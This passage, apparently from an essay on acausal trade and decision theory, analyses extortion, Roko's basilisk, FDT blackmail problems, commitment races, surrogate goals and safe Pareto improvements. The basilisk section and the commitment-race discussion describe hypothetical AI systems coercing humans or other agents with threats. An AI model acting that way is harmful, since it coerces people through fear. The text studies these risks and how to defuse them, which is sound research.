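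These replies show that the uncertainty isn't unique to evidential cooperation, but they don't give Row an estimate to act on. The advice that holds up best under this uncertainty requires the least knowledge of distant agents' values. One example is to avoid wasteful contests. Much of this advice already has ordinary justifications.

### What do such agents owe to those with nothing to offer?

The warning that such agents are not friendly by default matters most to those who cannot repay them. In So8res's example, an AI system that wants only paperclips would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. People who release such a system in the hope of a reward are like the rock if they would release it whether or not it would repay them. To give it a reason to repay them, they would need to understand it well enough to tell a system that would repay them from one that would only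 appear to, and to release only the former.

The other players the agent might meet can change this. Suppose a tenth of them are such rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. In the standard game, cooperating with everyone earns the agent 3 on average. Exploiting the rocks earns it 5 from them but only 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.4. So8res accepts the logic but doubts that the universe contains many players who punish agents for exploiting rocks.

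Distant friends might instead offer the system paperclips in return for sparing its makers. So8res thinks they would have to offer more than it could make from whatever it gave up, and that they could do more good with the same resources elsewhere. Securing a very small share, such as a single star system, would take fewer paperclips, and civilisations that fared better might think it worth the trade. So8res finds even this unlikely, but allows that friendly aliens might trade for stored records of human minds and give those minds somewhere to live. This would depend on the aliens' compassion, which no decision theory guarantees.

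This appears to contradict Oesterheld's claim that the powerful have reason to help those who can't repay them, but he extends that help only to agents who reason superrationally, and So8res's rock doesn't reason at all. The two accounts do disagree about a weak civilisation that cooperates superrationally. By Oesterheld's reasoning, a stronger agent should help it if doing so is good evidence that still stronger agents will help in turn. So8res expects the stronger agent to first compare the help it can expect with everything it could take, and it may decide that it gains more by using the weak civilisation as raw material.

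## Can a distant agent extort someone who reasons this way?

In the earlier example of acausal trade, one civilisation protects animals because it predicts that another will make art for it in return. Suppose instead that the second civilisation already has art and would burn it unless the first protected animals. The first might then protect animals to save the art. If predicting a reward can change what it does, predicting a punishment presumably could too.

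Because nothing she does affects a civilisation in another galaxy, a causal decision theorist can ignore its promises and threats, unless she suspects that she is part of a simulation it is running. Someone who treats distant agents' choices as depending on her own gives up this defence. The worry is that she can't benefit from their promises without also exposing herself to their threats.

### Offers and threats

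Stuart Armstrong describes extortion as a series of choices in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener can leave things as they are, which Armstrong calls the default, or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If she resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. This is extortion if four things are true:

- Surrender is the threatener's best outcome.
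- The victim prefers the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either backing down or the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

An example from *Factors of extortion scenarios* meets all four conditions. Row and Column each have $10,000. Column has a button that would destroy all of Row's money but cost him $500 to press, and he threatens to press it unless she sends him $1,000.

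| Outcome | Column has | Row has |
|---|---|---|
| Default: no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Row surrenders | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Row resists and Column backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Row resists and Column presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Now suppose Column offers to mend Row's roof for $1,000 and will walk away if she refuses. This isn't extortion, because walking away leaves Row no worse off than if Column had never come. It is still a threat of a sort, and Armstrong points out that trade negotiations are full of such threats.

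People often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought countries could by default station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them looks like a blackmailer. But if the couple merely appeared in the background of another picture, he might be charging a reasonable fee for not using it. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong repeats his view that the default is almost all that distinguishes extortion from an offer to trade.

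Under the definition of extortion given at the start, the default is what the other party would do if threats never worked. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes a similar default, which is what the other party would do if he didn't think of his target as someone who responds to incentives. Suppose a man demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. He is extorting money if he would have saved the child without expecting payment, but selling a service if he doesn't care about children and would have let the child drown.

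This test gives threateners a reason to change themselves. If Column makes himself enjoy destroying Row's money, he will want to press the button whether or not threats work, so his demand becomes an offer to hold back. The commenter replies that Column wouldn't have changed himself unless he expected Row to respond to incentives, so the test should apply to Column as he would have been without that expectation. To apply the test this way, Row would have to know how Column acquired his tastes. She might learn this about a neighbour, but she is unlikely to learn it about a stranger in another galaxy. She and the stranger also share no customs that could settle what counts as the default.

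Nesov doubts that the default belongs in decision theory. Once Column has made his demand, the outcome in which he makes none is no longer possible, and the remaining options can have the same payoffs whether he is threatening or trading. Nesov suspects that people just call a situation "blackmail" when they feel they shouldn't cooperate.

Another commenter suggests asking whom Row would like to attract. If she is known to accept good trades, more traders will choose her, which she will welcome, but if she is known to give in to threats, she will also draw more threateners, which she will regret. This test compares the results of two reputations instead of looking for a default. Row still has to work out how others would have behaved if her policy had been different, but functional decision theory (FDT) requires her to answer that kind of question anyway.

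### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of the worry dates from July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that punishes people for what they did before it existed. The AI would be very powerful and try to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Because it could do more good by existing sooner, it might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would then give more.

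Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument were right, merely learning about it would put a person at risk.

Other users mostly rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. The ban made the argument famous and led outsiders to assume that the forum's users believed it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work.

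The argument requires all of the following:

1. Someone will build an AI that would have benefited from more help in the past.
2. A person today can predict whether that AI will punish people who didn't help, and her prediction depends on what it will really do.
3. The AI will be able to find out what she knew and did.
4. It will carry out the punishment, although her choice is already in the past.
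5. She will give in.

Yudkowsky's fullest reply dates from 2014, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints it. He argues that the AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment. By the time it exists, the person has either helped or not, so punishing her would use resources and gain nothing. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore not punish her. He acknowledges that this is not conclusive, since the assumption behind it may not hold under other decision theories. An AI that follows FDT might carry out a threat after the event, much as the traveller pays her driver after reaching the city.

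But bluffing would suit the AI better. If the person believes the threat, the AI has already gained whatever it can from her belief, and it can avoid using resources to punish anyone. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which a player convinces the other that he will cooperate and then defects. Here, defecting means leaving the person alone. She would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI makes decisions to be sure it was not bluffing. He wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become this kind of target even if they tried. Nobody would have a reason to try, either, since success would only give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

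One reader asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if that made them even slightly more likely to help. A short calculation shows what this would require. Suppose a person's help is worth G to the AI and punishing her costs it K. She helps with probability a if it is the kind of AI that punishes, and with probability b if it isn't. Punishing is worthwhile only if

(a − b) × G > (1 − a) × K.

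If G is 100, K is 1 and b is 30 per cent, then a needs to be only about 0.7 percentage points higher than b. The AI's loss from punishing her therefore protects her only weakly if the AI is powerful and her help is valuable. She is better protected by not knowing which kind of AI people will eventually build. Reading an argument about a possible AI doesn't tell her this, so she is equally likely to help in either case. Then a equals b, and punishing her is a waste however valuable her help would have been. The same is true if she would refuse whatever she believed, because a and b are then both zero.

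For the threat to work, she would need to understand more than how the AI reasons about punishment. Knowing that an AI could reason this way is not evidence that a particular one will. She also doesn't know what it would want from her, and other possible AIs might want the opposite.

The subject has nevertheless distressed some people. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reports that about once a month a new user shows up frightened of the basilisk or something like it. Explanations rarely help, because the person soon thinks of a special case that the explanation didn't cover. Raemon thinks that many of them are caught in a loop of anxiety that further study makes worse.

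Raemon advises finding something else interesting to think about, getting enough sleep and exercise, and spending time with friends. Someone who can't let go of the fear could ask a friend for one or two serious conversations about it, or see a therapist or psychiatrist. One commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help. Raemon says these suggestions are guesses, but knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without worrying about extortion.

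### Two blackmail problems

The basilisk argument depends on the person giving in. Yudkowsky and Soares use two problems that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015 to argue that an agent who follows FDT would not give in.

In *mechanical blackmail*, Column has information that would incriminate both him and Row. He has written a program that will publish it unless Row sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts Row perfectly and starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Row then receives his demand.

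Under CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), she pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Column knows that she reasons like this, so he can safely blackmail her. Before he made his prediction, she would gladly have paid for a way to bind herself to refuse.

Under FDT, she compares the two possible outputs of her procedure. If it outputs "pay", Column starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he doesn't start it and she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse even if she received the demand, and since Column predicts her perfectly, he never sends it.

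She may also refuse if Column sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability e. A refuser then loses e × $1,000,000 on average, and someone who pays always loses $1,000, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1 per cent. At 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average. Row refuses even when she has received the demand and knows that Column has misjudged her. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this last rate as 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

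In general, FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer's error rate is lower than the demand divided by the threatened harm. It therefore recommends paying a blackmailer who demands little, threatens great harm and often misjudges people.

The other problem is *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Row has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a particular letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sent the letter because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

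| Row's policy on receiving the letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If the letter arrives, Row reasons under EDT that she can be certain there are no termites if she pays, and certain there are if she refuses. She therefore pays. But paying does nothing about termites, as the table shows. If there is a 1 per cent chance of them, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The defence that works for EDT in the smoking lesion case doesn't help here, because Row would pay even if she knew her own inclinations perfectly.

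CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, since neither her act nor her decision procedure affects whether she has termites. They differ on what would have happened had she paid. CDT implies that the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong, whereas FDT implies that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter.

The predictor makes no threat, because he has no power over the termites. He makes money by arranging for Row's payment to be good news. This is a particular danger for anyone who cooperates with distant agents on the grounds that their own cooperation would be good news about others. An updateless version of EDT would avoid it, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this remedy. Row would choose to refuse, because before the letter arrives, her policy is not evidence about whether she has termites.

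### Should someone pay once the demand has arrived?

Schwarz imagines a woman with a secret that would ruin her if exposed. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and she is certain she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once she has received the demand.

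A LessWrong reader called dxu replied that this assumes the person deciding is real. She might be the version of herself that the blackmailer imagines when he predicts her response. If that version refuses, the real person probably never receives a demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

Another reader objected that FDT recommends paying a small demand if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the rule above recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz replied that his objection needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough. The disagreement is therefore real, but for a demand this small it arises only if the blackmailer is almost never wrong.

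Schwarz would deter blackmail by changing what the victim wants. A proud person might rather expose her blackmailer than pay him, even if exposing him ruins her. Under CDT, she should then refuse, and anyone who knows how proud she is will leave her alone. She couldn't take revenge on someone in another galaxy, but if she hated giving in enough, she would still refuse.

The dispute concerns a person who has already received the demand and has made no commitment. Someone who agrees with Schwarz can still commit now to refusing all future threats.

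### Accepting exploitation without giving in to threats

Row's procedure can cooperate with strangers who are likely enough to choose as she does, accepting that some will defect, and still refuse to give in to anyone who threatens her. Yudkowsky asserted in 2010 that agents could accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he said nobody had yet proved this formally.

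Yudkowsky and Soares show why refusing to pay can remove the motive to threaten, but their argument covers only one target facing one accurate predictor. Extending it to everyone who reasons alike is an inference. If Row's reasoning leads her to refuse, it leads the others to refuse too, so she should compare what happens when they all refuse with what happens when they all pay.

Suppose Column can threaten many people with his button, which he has set up to destroy the money of anyone who refuses to pay. He can't tell them apart. He gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $500 on each who refuses, so threatening them is profitable only if more than a third pay. Some always pay, and the rest reason as Row does.

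| Always pay | If Row's group pays | If Row's group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Column threatens everyone; each loses $1,000 | Column would lose $200 per threat, so he makes none |
| 50% | Column threatens everyone; each loses $1,000 | Column gains $250 per threat; each refuser loses $10,000 |

In the first case, refusing protects both the group and the people who would have paid. In the second, so many others pay that the group does better by paying too. A shared refusal therefore works only if the group is large enough or Column can recognise its members. If he can recognise them, he threatens only the people who pay.

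Distant agents can seldom identify particular individuals. But a threatener that knows enough about Row to expect her to understand its threat may also know enough to foresee her refusal. A threatener that ignores how people like her would respond is more dangerous to her, because her refusal can't deter it. If its threat is real, FDT recommends giving in whenever that would be less bad for her than the threatened harm.

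Very large threats are a further difficulty for the proposal. The greater the harm, the fewer mistakes a blackmailer can make before FDT recommends paying him. When Column demands $1,000 and threatens $1 trillion in harm, Row should pay if Column wrongly targets more than one refuser in a billion. So Row's willingness to risk a small, limited loss by cooperating with a defector doesn't show that she should also risk defying an enormous threat.

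### Agents that can read each other

Much of the case against the basilisk depends on how little humans know about future AI systems. In a comment on Raemon's post, Wei Dai agreed that extortion between humans and AI probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. Such systems might understand one another well enough for threats to work. Dai thought that fully understanding the problem would require answers to philosophical questions that humans are unlikely to settle soon without help from superintelligent AI.

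Bluffing might also become harder. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers powerful AI systems that can make commitments others can check, for example by creating subordinate agents that must follow instructions others can inspect. An AI could use this ability to promise to cooperate with any system that has made the same promise, as programs that read each other's code do. It could also prove that it will carry out a threat. The Center also warns that several systems might each lock in demands that the others can't meet.

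## Can one policy welcome cooperation and refuse threats?

Refusing every threat protects Row only if she and Column agree about what counts as a threat. If each resolves never to accept less than a fair share, but their ideas of a fair share differ slightly, each will see the other's demand as extortion, and both will lose something they could have divided. This difficulty is easy to miss in the standard game, because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for both players to aim at. It is clearer in a *bargaining problem*, where both sides want an agreement but prefer different ones.

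### Commitment races

Suppose Row and Column can share 10 units, and each can commit to demanding either 4 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, the two players fight and get nothing.

| | Column demands 4 | Column demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Row demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Row demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If Row knows that Column has committed to demanding 6, her best reply is to demand 4, so a player who commits first and makes sure the other knows it gets 6. If Row has to choose without knowing Column's demand, demanding 4 gets her 4 for certain. Demanding 6 gets her 6q on average, where q is the probability that Column demands 4, so it is better if q is above 2/3. If both players are that confident that the other will demand 4, both demand 6 and get nothing.

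The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Daniel Kokotajlo named the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It concerns agents who look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how a situation arose. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Such agents gain by committing early.

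"Early" here means before an agent has learned much about the other, regardless of clock time, so agents who will never meet can still race to commit if they can predict each other. The more Row learns about Column, the more likely she is to discover that Column has made a commitment she has to adapt to. This gives her a reason to commit before she has thought carefully, when she is most likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

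Agents can clash in this way even when both mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 12 units of fuel, and Column can't use more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Row gets 8 of a possible 12 and Column gets 4 of a possible 6. If Row follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 8, while Column follows Nash and demands 6, their demands total 14 units and each thinks the other is the bully.

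Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not avoid this, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. Damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't make lifelong commitments on a whim, as a program could by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

A commitment that lapses when demands clash would avoid the fight. But DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), points out that others could exploit this by demanding more from an agent they know will back down. A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the method could stop a small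 overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

### Graded refusal

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Suppose Column proposes how to divide 12, and a fair split is 6 each. If Row accepts 6 or more and refuses anything less, Column does best by offering 6. But if Column offers 5, perhaps through an honest mistake, Row refuses and both get nothing.

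Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler rule, under which Row refuses unfair offers only often enough to make them unprofitable. If Column offers 5 and keeps 7, she accepts with probability just under 6/7. He then averages just under 7 × 6/7 = 6, the amount a fair offer would have earned him. More generally, if he keeps k > 6, she accepts with probability just under 6/k.

| Column offers | Column keeps | Row accepts just under | Row's average |
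|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 86% of the time | 4.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.5 |

Column's average is just under 6 in every case, and Row can lower it slightly further by making worse offers. Refusing these offers outright would have earned her nothing. As the wider proposal recommends, she accepts some exploitation without giving anyone a reason to exploit her.

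The same method works for threats. In the earlier example, Column could press a button that would destroy Row's $10,000 and cost him $500, and he demanded $1,000 not to press it. If she pays with probability s, he gains 1,000s − 500(1 − s) on average, which is a loss if s is below 1/3. She can therefore pay just under a third of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If he threatens her anyway, she loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if she never pays.

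How often Row can give in to a threat depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out. In one game of Chicken, each driver's payoff is −100 for a crash, 5 for driving straight while the other swerves, and 2 for a fair result. If the other driver refuses to swerve, Row can swerve about 97 per cent of the time and he will still average less than the 2 he would get from a fair result. But if Column lost nothing by carrying out his threat, any chance of Row giving in would make the threat worthwhile, so she would have to refuse every time.

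Row also needs to know the other side's payoffs to work out the right probability. If she knows nothing about them, she can only refuse. Graded refusal is therefore most useful with partners she understands well, and it improves little on flat refusal when a distant stranger makes the threat.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Suppose Row and Column each believe they deserve 7 of the 12 units. Column offers 5 and keeps 7. Row thinks Column's fair share is 5, so she accepts with probability just under 5/7; otherwise, both get nothing. Column averages just under 5 and Row about 3.6, so together they lose about 3.4 of the 12 units to an honest disagreement.

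The next table shows what happens if Column always proposes the division he thinks fair.

| Column thinks he deserves | Row thinks she deserves | Row accepts about | Column's average | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% of the time | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 6 | 86% | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 83% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 71% | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Neither player gains by exaggerating. If Column raises his claim from 6 to 7, his average falls very slightly. If Row raises hers, she loses about 1 unit when he claims 6, and 0.7 units when he claims 7.

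This protection works only if Column stands by his own idea of fairness. If he knows that Row claims 7, he can offer her 7 and keep 5 for certain, which is slightly more than he would average by risking a refusal. But if he always gives way, she gains by claiming more. To discourage inflated claims, both players must sometimes risk getting nothing when they could have accepted an unfair deal.

### Does one agent's fairness make others fair?

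In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni disputes the hope that an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) can settle what others do by being fair herself. He considers the advice to follow what he calls the Fair Policy, which is to commit to asking for a fair share and to reject greedy demands more often the greedier they are. He argues that even if everyone who follows this policy has the same idea of fairness, it solves the bargaining problem only under one of two assumptions.

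One assumption is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will choose the Fair Policy. If they have to commit before communicating, they would need to share a decision procedure and recognise that each one's choice settles the others'. But two agents can both follow FDT and still have different procedures. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, so a method that worked well for one may have worked badly for the other. And they may face important bargains long before they have found the best way to reason about them.

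The other assumption is that Column will look at Row's policy and choose his best response. But Row has avoided adapting her policy to his because she doesn't want him to exploit her. He may do the same for the same reason.

A small extension of the first game shows how much depends on likeness. Suppose the players can also demand 5. With probability t, Column's choice depends on the same computation as Row's, so he makes the same demand. Otherwise, he demands 4 with probability g and 5 with probability 1 − g. Demanding 5 then gets her 5 in every case. Demanding 6 succeeds only if Column is unrelated to her and demands 4, so it is worth

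6 × (1 − t) × g.

If t is at least 1/6, demanding 6 can't be worth more than 5, so FDT recommends the fair demand of 5 whatever g is. But if t is 0.05 and g is 0.95, demanding 6 is worth about 5.4, so FDT recommends the greedy demand. Even if Row demands 5, an unrelated Column who expects her to yield may demand 6 and start a fight.

Defenders of graded refusal reply that nobody gains by making unfair demands of an agent who uses it. It also makes no difference who commits first, since she responds to an offer of 4 the same way whether or not the other player has committed to it. This is a good reply if the opponent knows her policy. DiGiovanni's objection concerns an opponent who committed before learning her policy because he expected a softer one. His demand turns out badly for both of them, but it may have been reasonable given what he believed.

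Another reply is that experience will teach most agents to expect fair bargaining. DiGiovanni agrees that greedy demands are unlikely to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. He also expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and denies only that FDT guarantees this.

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, worth, say, 100 to each side. If the other agent refuses, the first offers an outcome worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. If both sides make such concessions, they should meet at an outcome that wastes some value but is better than fighting. Because each concession also leaves the other side slightly worse off, neither side gains by holding out for one.

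DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part. He imagines Clippy, an AI system that doesn't share human values, bargaining with Friendly, one that does. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a ruinous fight. Clippy declines the procedure because it would remove the danger of that fight, and Friendly may then demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

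### Surrogate goals

The remaining proposals assume that bargaining will sometimes fail and are meant to make failure less harmful. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal* so that others will threaten that goal instead of what she originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently reached a similar one. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he compares the new goal to a "honeypot".

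Suppose Row has an agent bargain for her, and the agent hates the existence of a useless platinum sphere as much as it would hate losing her $10,000. Column can make the sphere for $499, while pressing his button costs $500. If the agent is equally likely to pay in response to either threat, he will threaten to make the sphere. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent pays the $1,000 he demands.

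| Column threatens | Row's average loss | Column's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy her money | $4,600 | $400.00 |
| To make the sphere | $600 | $400.40 |

Row pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal does not make her better at resisting extortion. She gains because a failed negotiation now produces a useless sphere and leaves her money intact. Column also gains slightly, so he has no reason to object.

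The arrangement works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way. Column will go back to threatening the money if the agent pays less often to prevent the sphere, and will have a reason to make more threats if it pays more often. DiGiovanni calls the required property *concession equivalence* and says that an agent who can't prove it perfectly may have to make the surrogate threat noticeably easier for the threatener. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener.

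If Row decides how firmly to bargain after arranging for failure to do her no harm, she will be tempted to refuse more often, and Column will lose by going along with the arrangement. Her agent isn't tempted in this way, because it really does hate the sphere. So surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that has this effect no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for games that people play through representatives. The players tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently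 than the players do.

In the first game above, for example, Row and Column might agree to settle peacefully for 3 each if both their representatives demand 6. They also tell the representatives to bargain as if a clash would still leave both sides with nothing. The representatives then make the same demands as before, and nobody can end up worse off. Suppose each representative demanded 6 a third of the time, which is an equilibrium of the original game and gives each player 4 on average. Their demands clash one time in nine, so the agreement raises that average to about 4.33.

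The gain disappears if the representatives take the softer penalty into account. If each player gets 3 from a clash, each representative demands 6 with probability 2/3 in the corresponding equilibrium. They then clash four times in nine, and the players again average 4. The method therefore requires representatives who play two games with the same structure in the same way, even when the real stakes differ.

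Column also needs assurance that Row won't demand more because he has agreed to the improvement. Researchers have proposed two tests. *Participation independence* requires Row to demand what she would have demanded if Column hadn't taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires her to demand what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that Column wouldn't take part. Suppose Row demands 60 per cent whether or not Column takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had she known in advance that he would refuse. She satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni reports that researchers have not settled which test is necessary.

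Later work removes the need for representatives. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners, Row and Column. The first time slot is worth 3 to Row and 1 to Column, the second is worth 1 to Row and 3 to Column, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

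A *renegotiation program* keeps its original demand but adds a fallback. If two such programs make clashing demands, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Here, they could fall back on the third slot, which gives each player 1. Against a program that does not renegotiate, a renegotiation program acts as it would without the fallback.

The programs might propose different improvements and recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. The programs then choose from the outcomes both accept. Under certain assumptions, each player will prefer a program that guarantees her at least the lowest payoff she gets in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. In the scheduling example, that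 payoff is 1. Row can safely offer such a fallback because it is no better for Column than giving in to her completely, so it gives him no reason to hold out.

This guarantee rules out disaster but does not make bargains fair. In the division of 12, giving everything to Column is efficient, so Row's guaranteed payoff is 0, the same as if the two fail to agree. The guarantee is valuable when fighting is worse than surrender. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one side demands half of a contested prize, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Renegotiation leaves both demands in place, but if the demands clash, the two sides fight over the prize without using the device.

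The players must also believe that nobody will bargain harder against them because they are willing to renegotiate. Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in the argument for this assumption. The program offers its fallback to anyone who renegotiates at all, so an opponent loses little by bargaining more aggressively against it. DiGiovanni thinks withholding the fallback from such opponents would be enough, but as of April 2026 he had not confirmed that this works.

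*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to improvements by any standard for ranking outcomes, in addition to those that benefit every player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. In one version, the players promise to let the result of a "token game", which has no stakes of its own, decide how they will act in the real one. A mock battle could replace a war in this way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for finding out whether an improvement exists for some kinds of promise, and show that the problem is NP-hard for others, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

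### Updatelessness that stays open to new ideas

Updatelessness makes an agent's refusals credible, but it can also tie her to a policy she chose out of ignorance. *Open-minded updatelessness*, the 2023 proposal by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, aims to prevent this. When Row thinks of a possibility she had overlooked, she asks what she would have committed to if she had been aware of it from the start.

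Suppose Column resolved to insist on the Nash solution when dividing the fuel with Row, because he had never heard of any other. He later learns of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and finds it equally reasonable. If he is open-minded, he can decide that he would have committed to accepting anything between the two, including Row's demand for 8. But he does not soften his position merely because he learns that she has locked in that demand. If he did, she would have a reason to lock in a larger one.

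Column therefore has to separate new ideas about bargaining from news about his opponent, Row, which is difficult when he gets the idea from her. He also has to work out what he would have chosen without the news, and convince Row that he reasons this way. DiGiovanni considers these big assumptions, because it usually makes sense to use all the information one has.

Even if they hold, two open-minded agents can still clash. Each ignores the other's demand to keep its bargaining power, so they are in the same position as players who choose simultaneously. In the first game above, Row will demand 6 if she would originally have thought Column more than 2/3 likely to yield, and Column may have started out equally confident that she would yield.

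## Do people and AI systems cooperate because they expect others to think alike?

The six friends who cooperated in Hofstadter's game gave reasons that had little to do with thinking alike. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments with larger groups, and computer scientists have had language models play the same games. In both cases, counting how many players cooperate is easier than finding out why.

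### When people don't know the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, compared how people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. Students played a series of games on a computer, against a different opponent each time. They played each dilemma in three versions, one knowing that the opponent had defected, one knowing that the opponent had cooperated, and one not knowing the opponent's move.

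| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

The opponent must have either cooperated or defected. A player who would defect in either case seems to have no reason to cooperate just because she doesn't know which it is. This reasoning applies the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If everyone followed it, between 3 and 16 per cent of players would cooperate without knowing the opponent's choice.

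The pattern makes sense under evidential decision theory (EDT). While Row doesn't know Column's move, her own choice can be evidence about it. Once she knows the move, her choice gives no further evidence, and she should defect whatever Column did. Shafir and Tversky instead think that people facing an uncertain outcome often fail to work through each possibility in turn, and they explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. Their idea of quasi-magical thinking, mentioned earlier, also fits the pattern.

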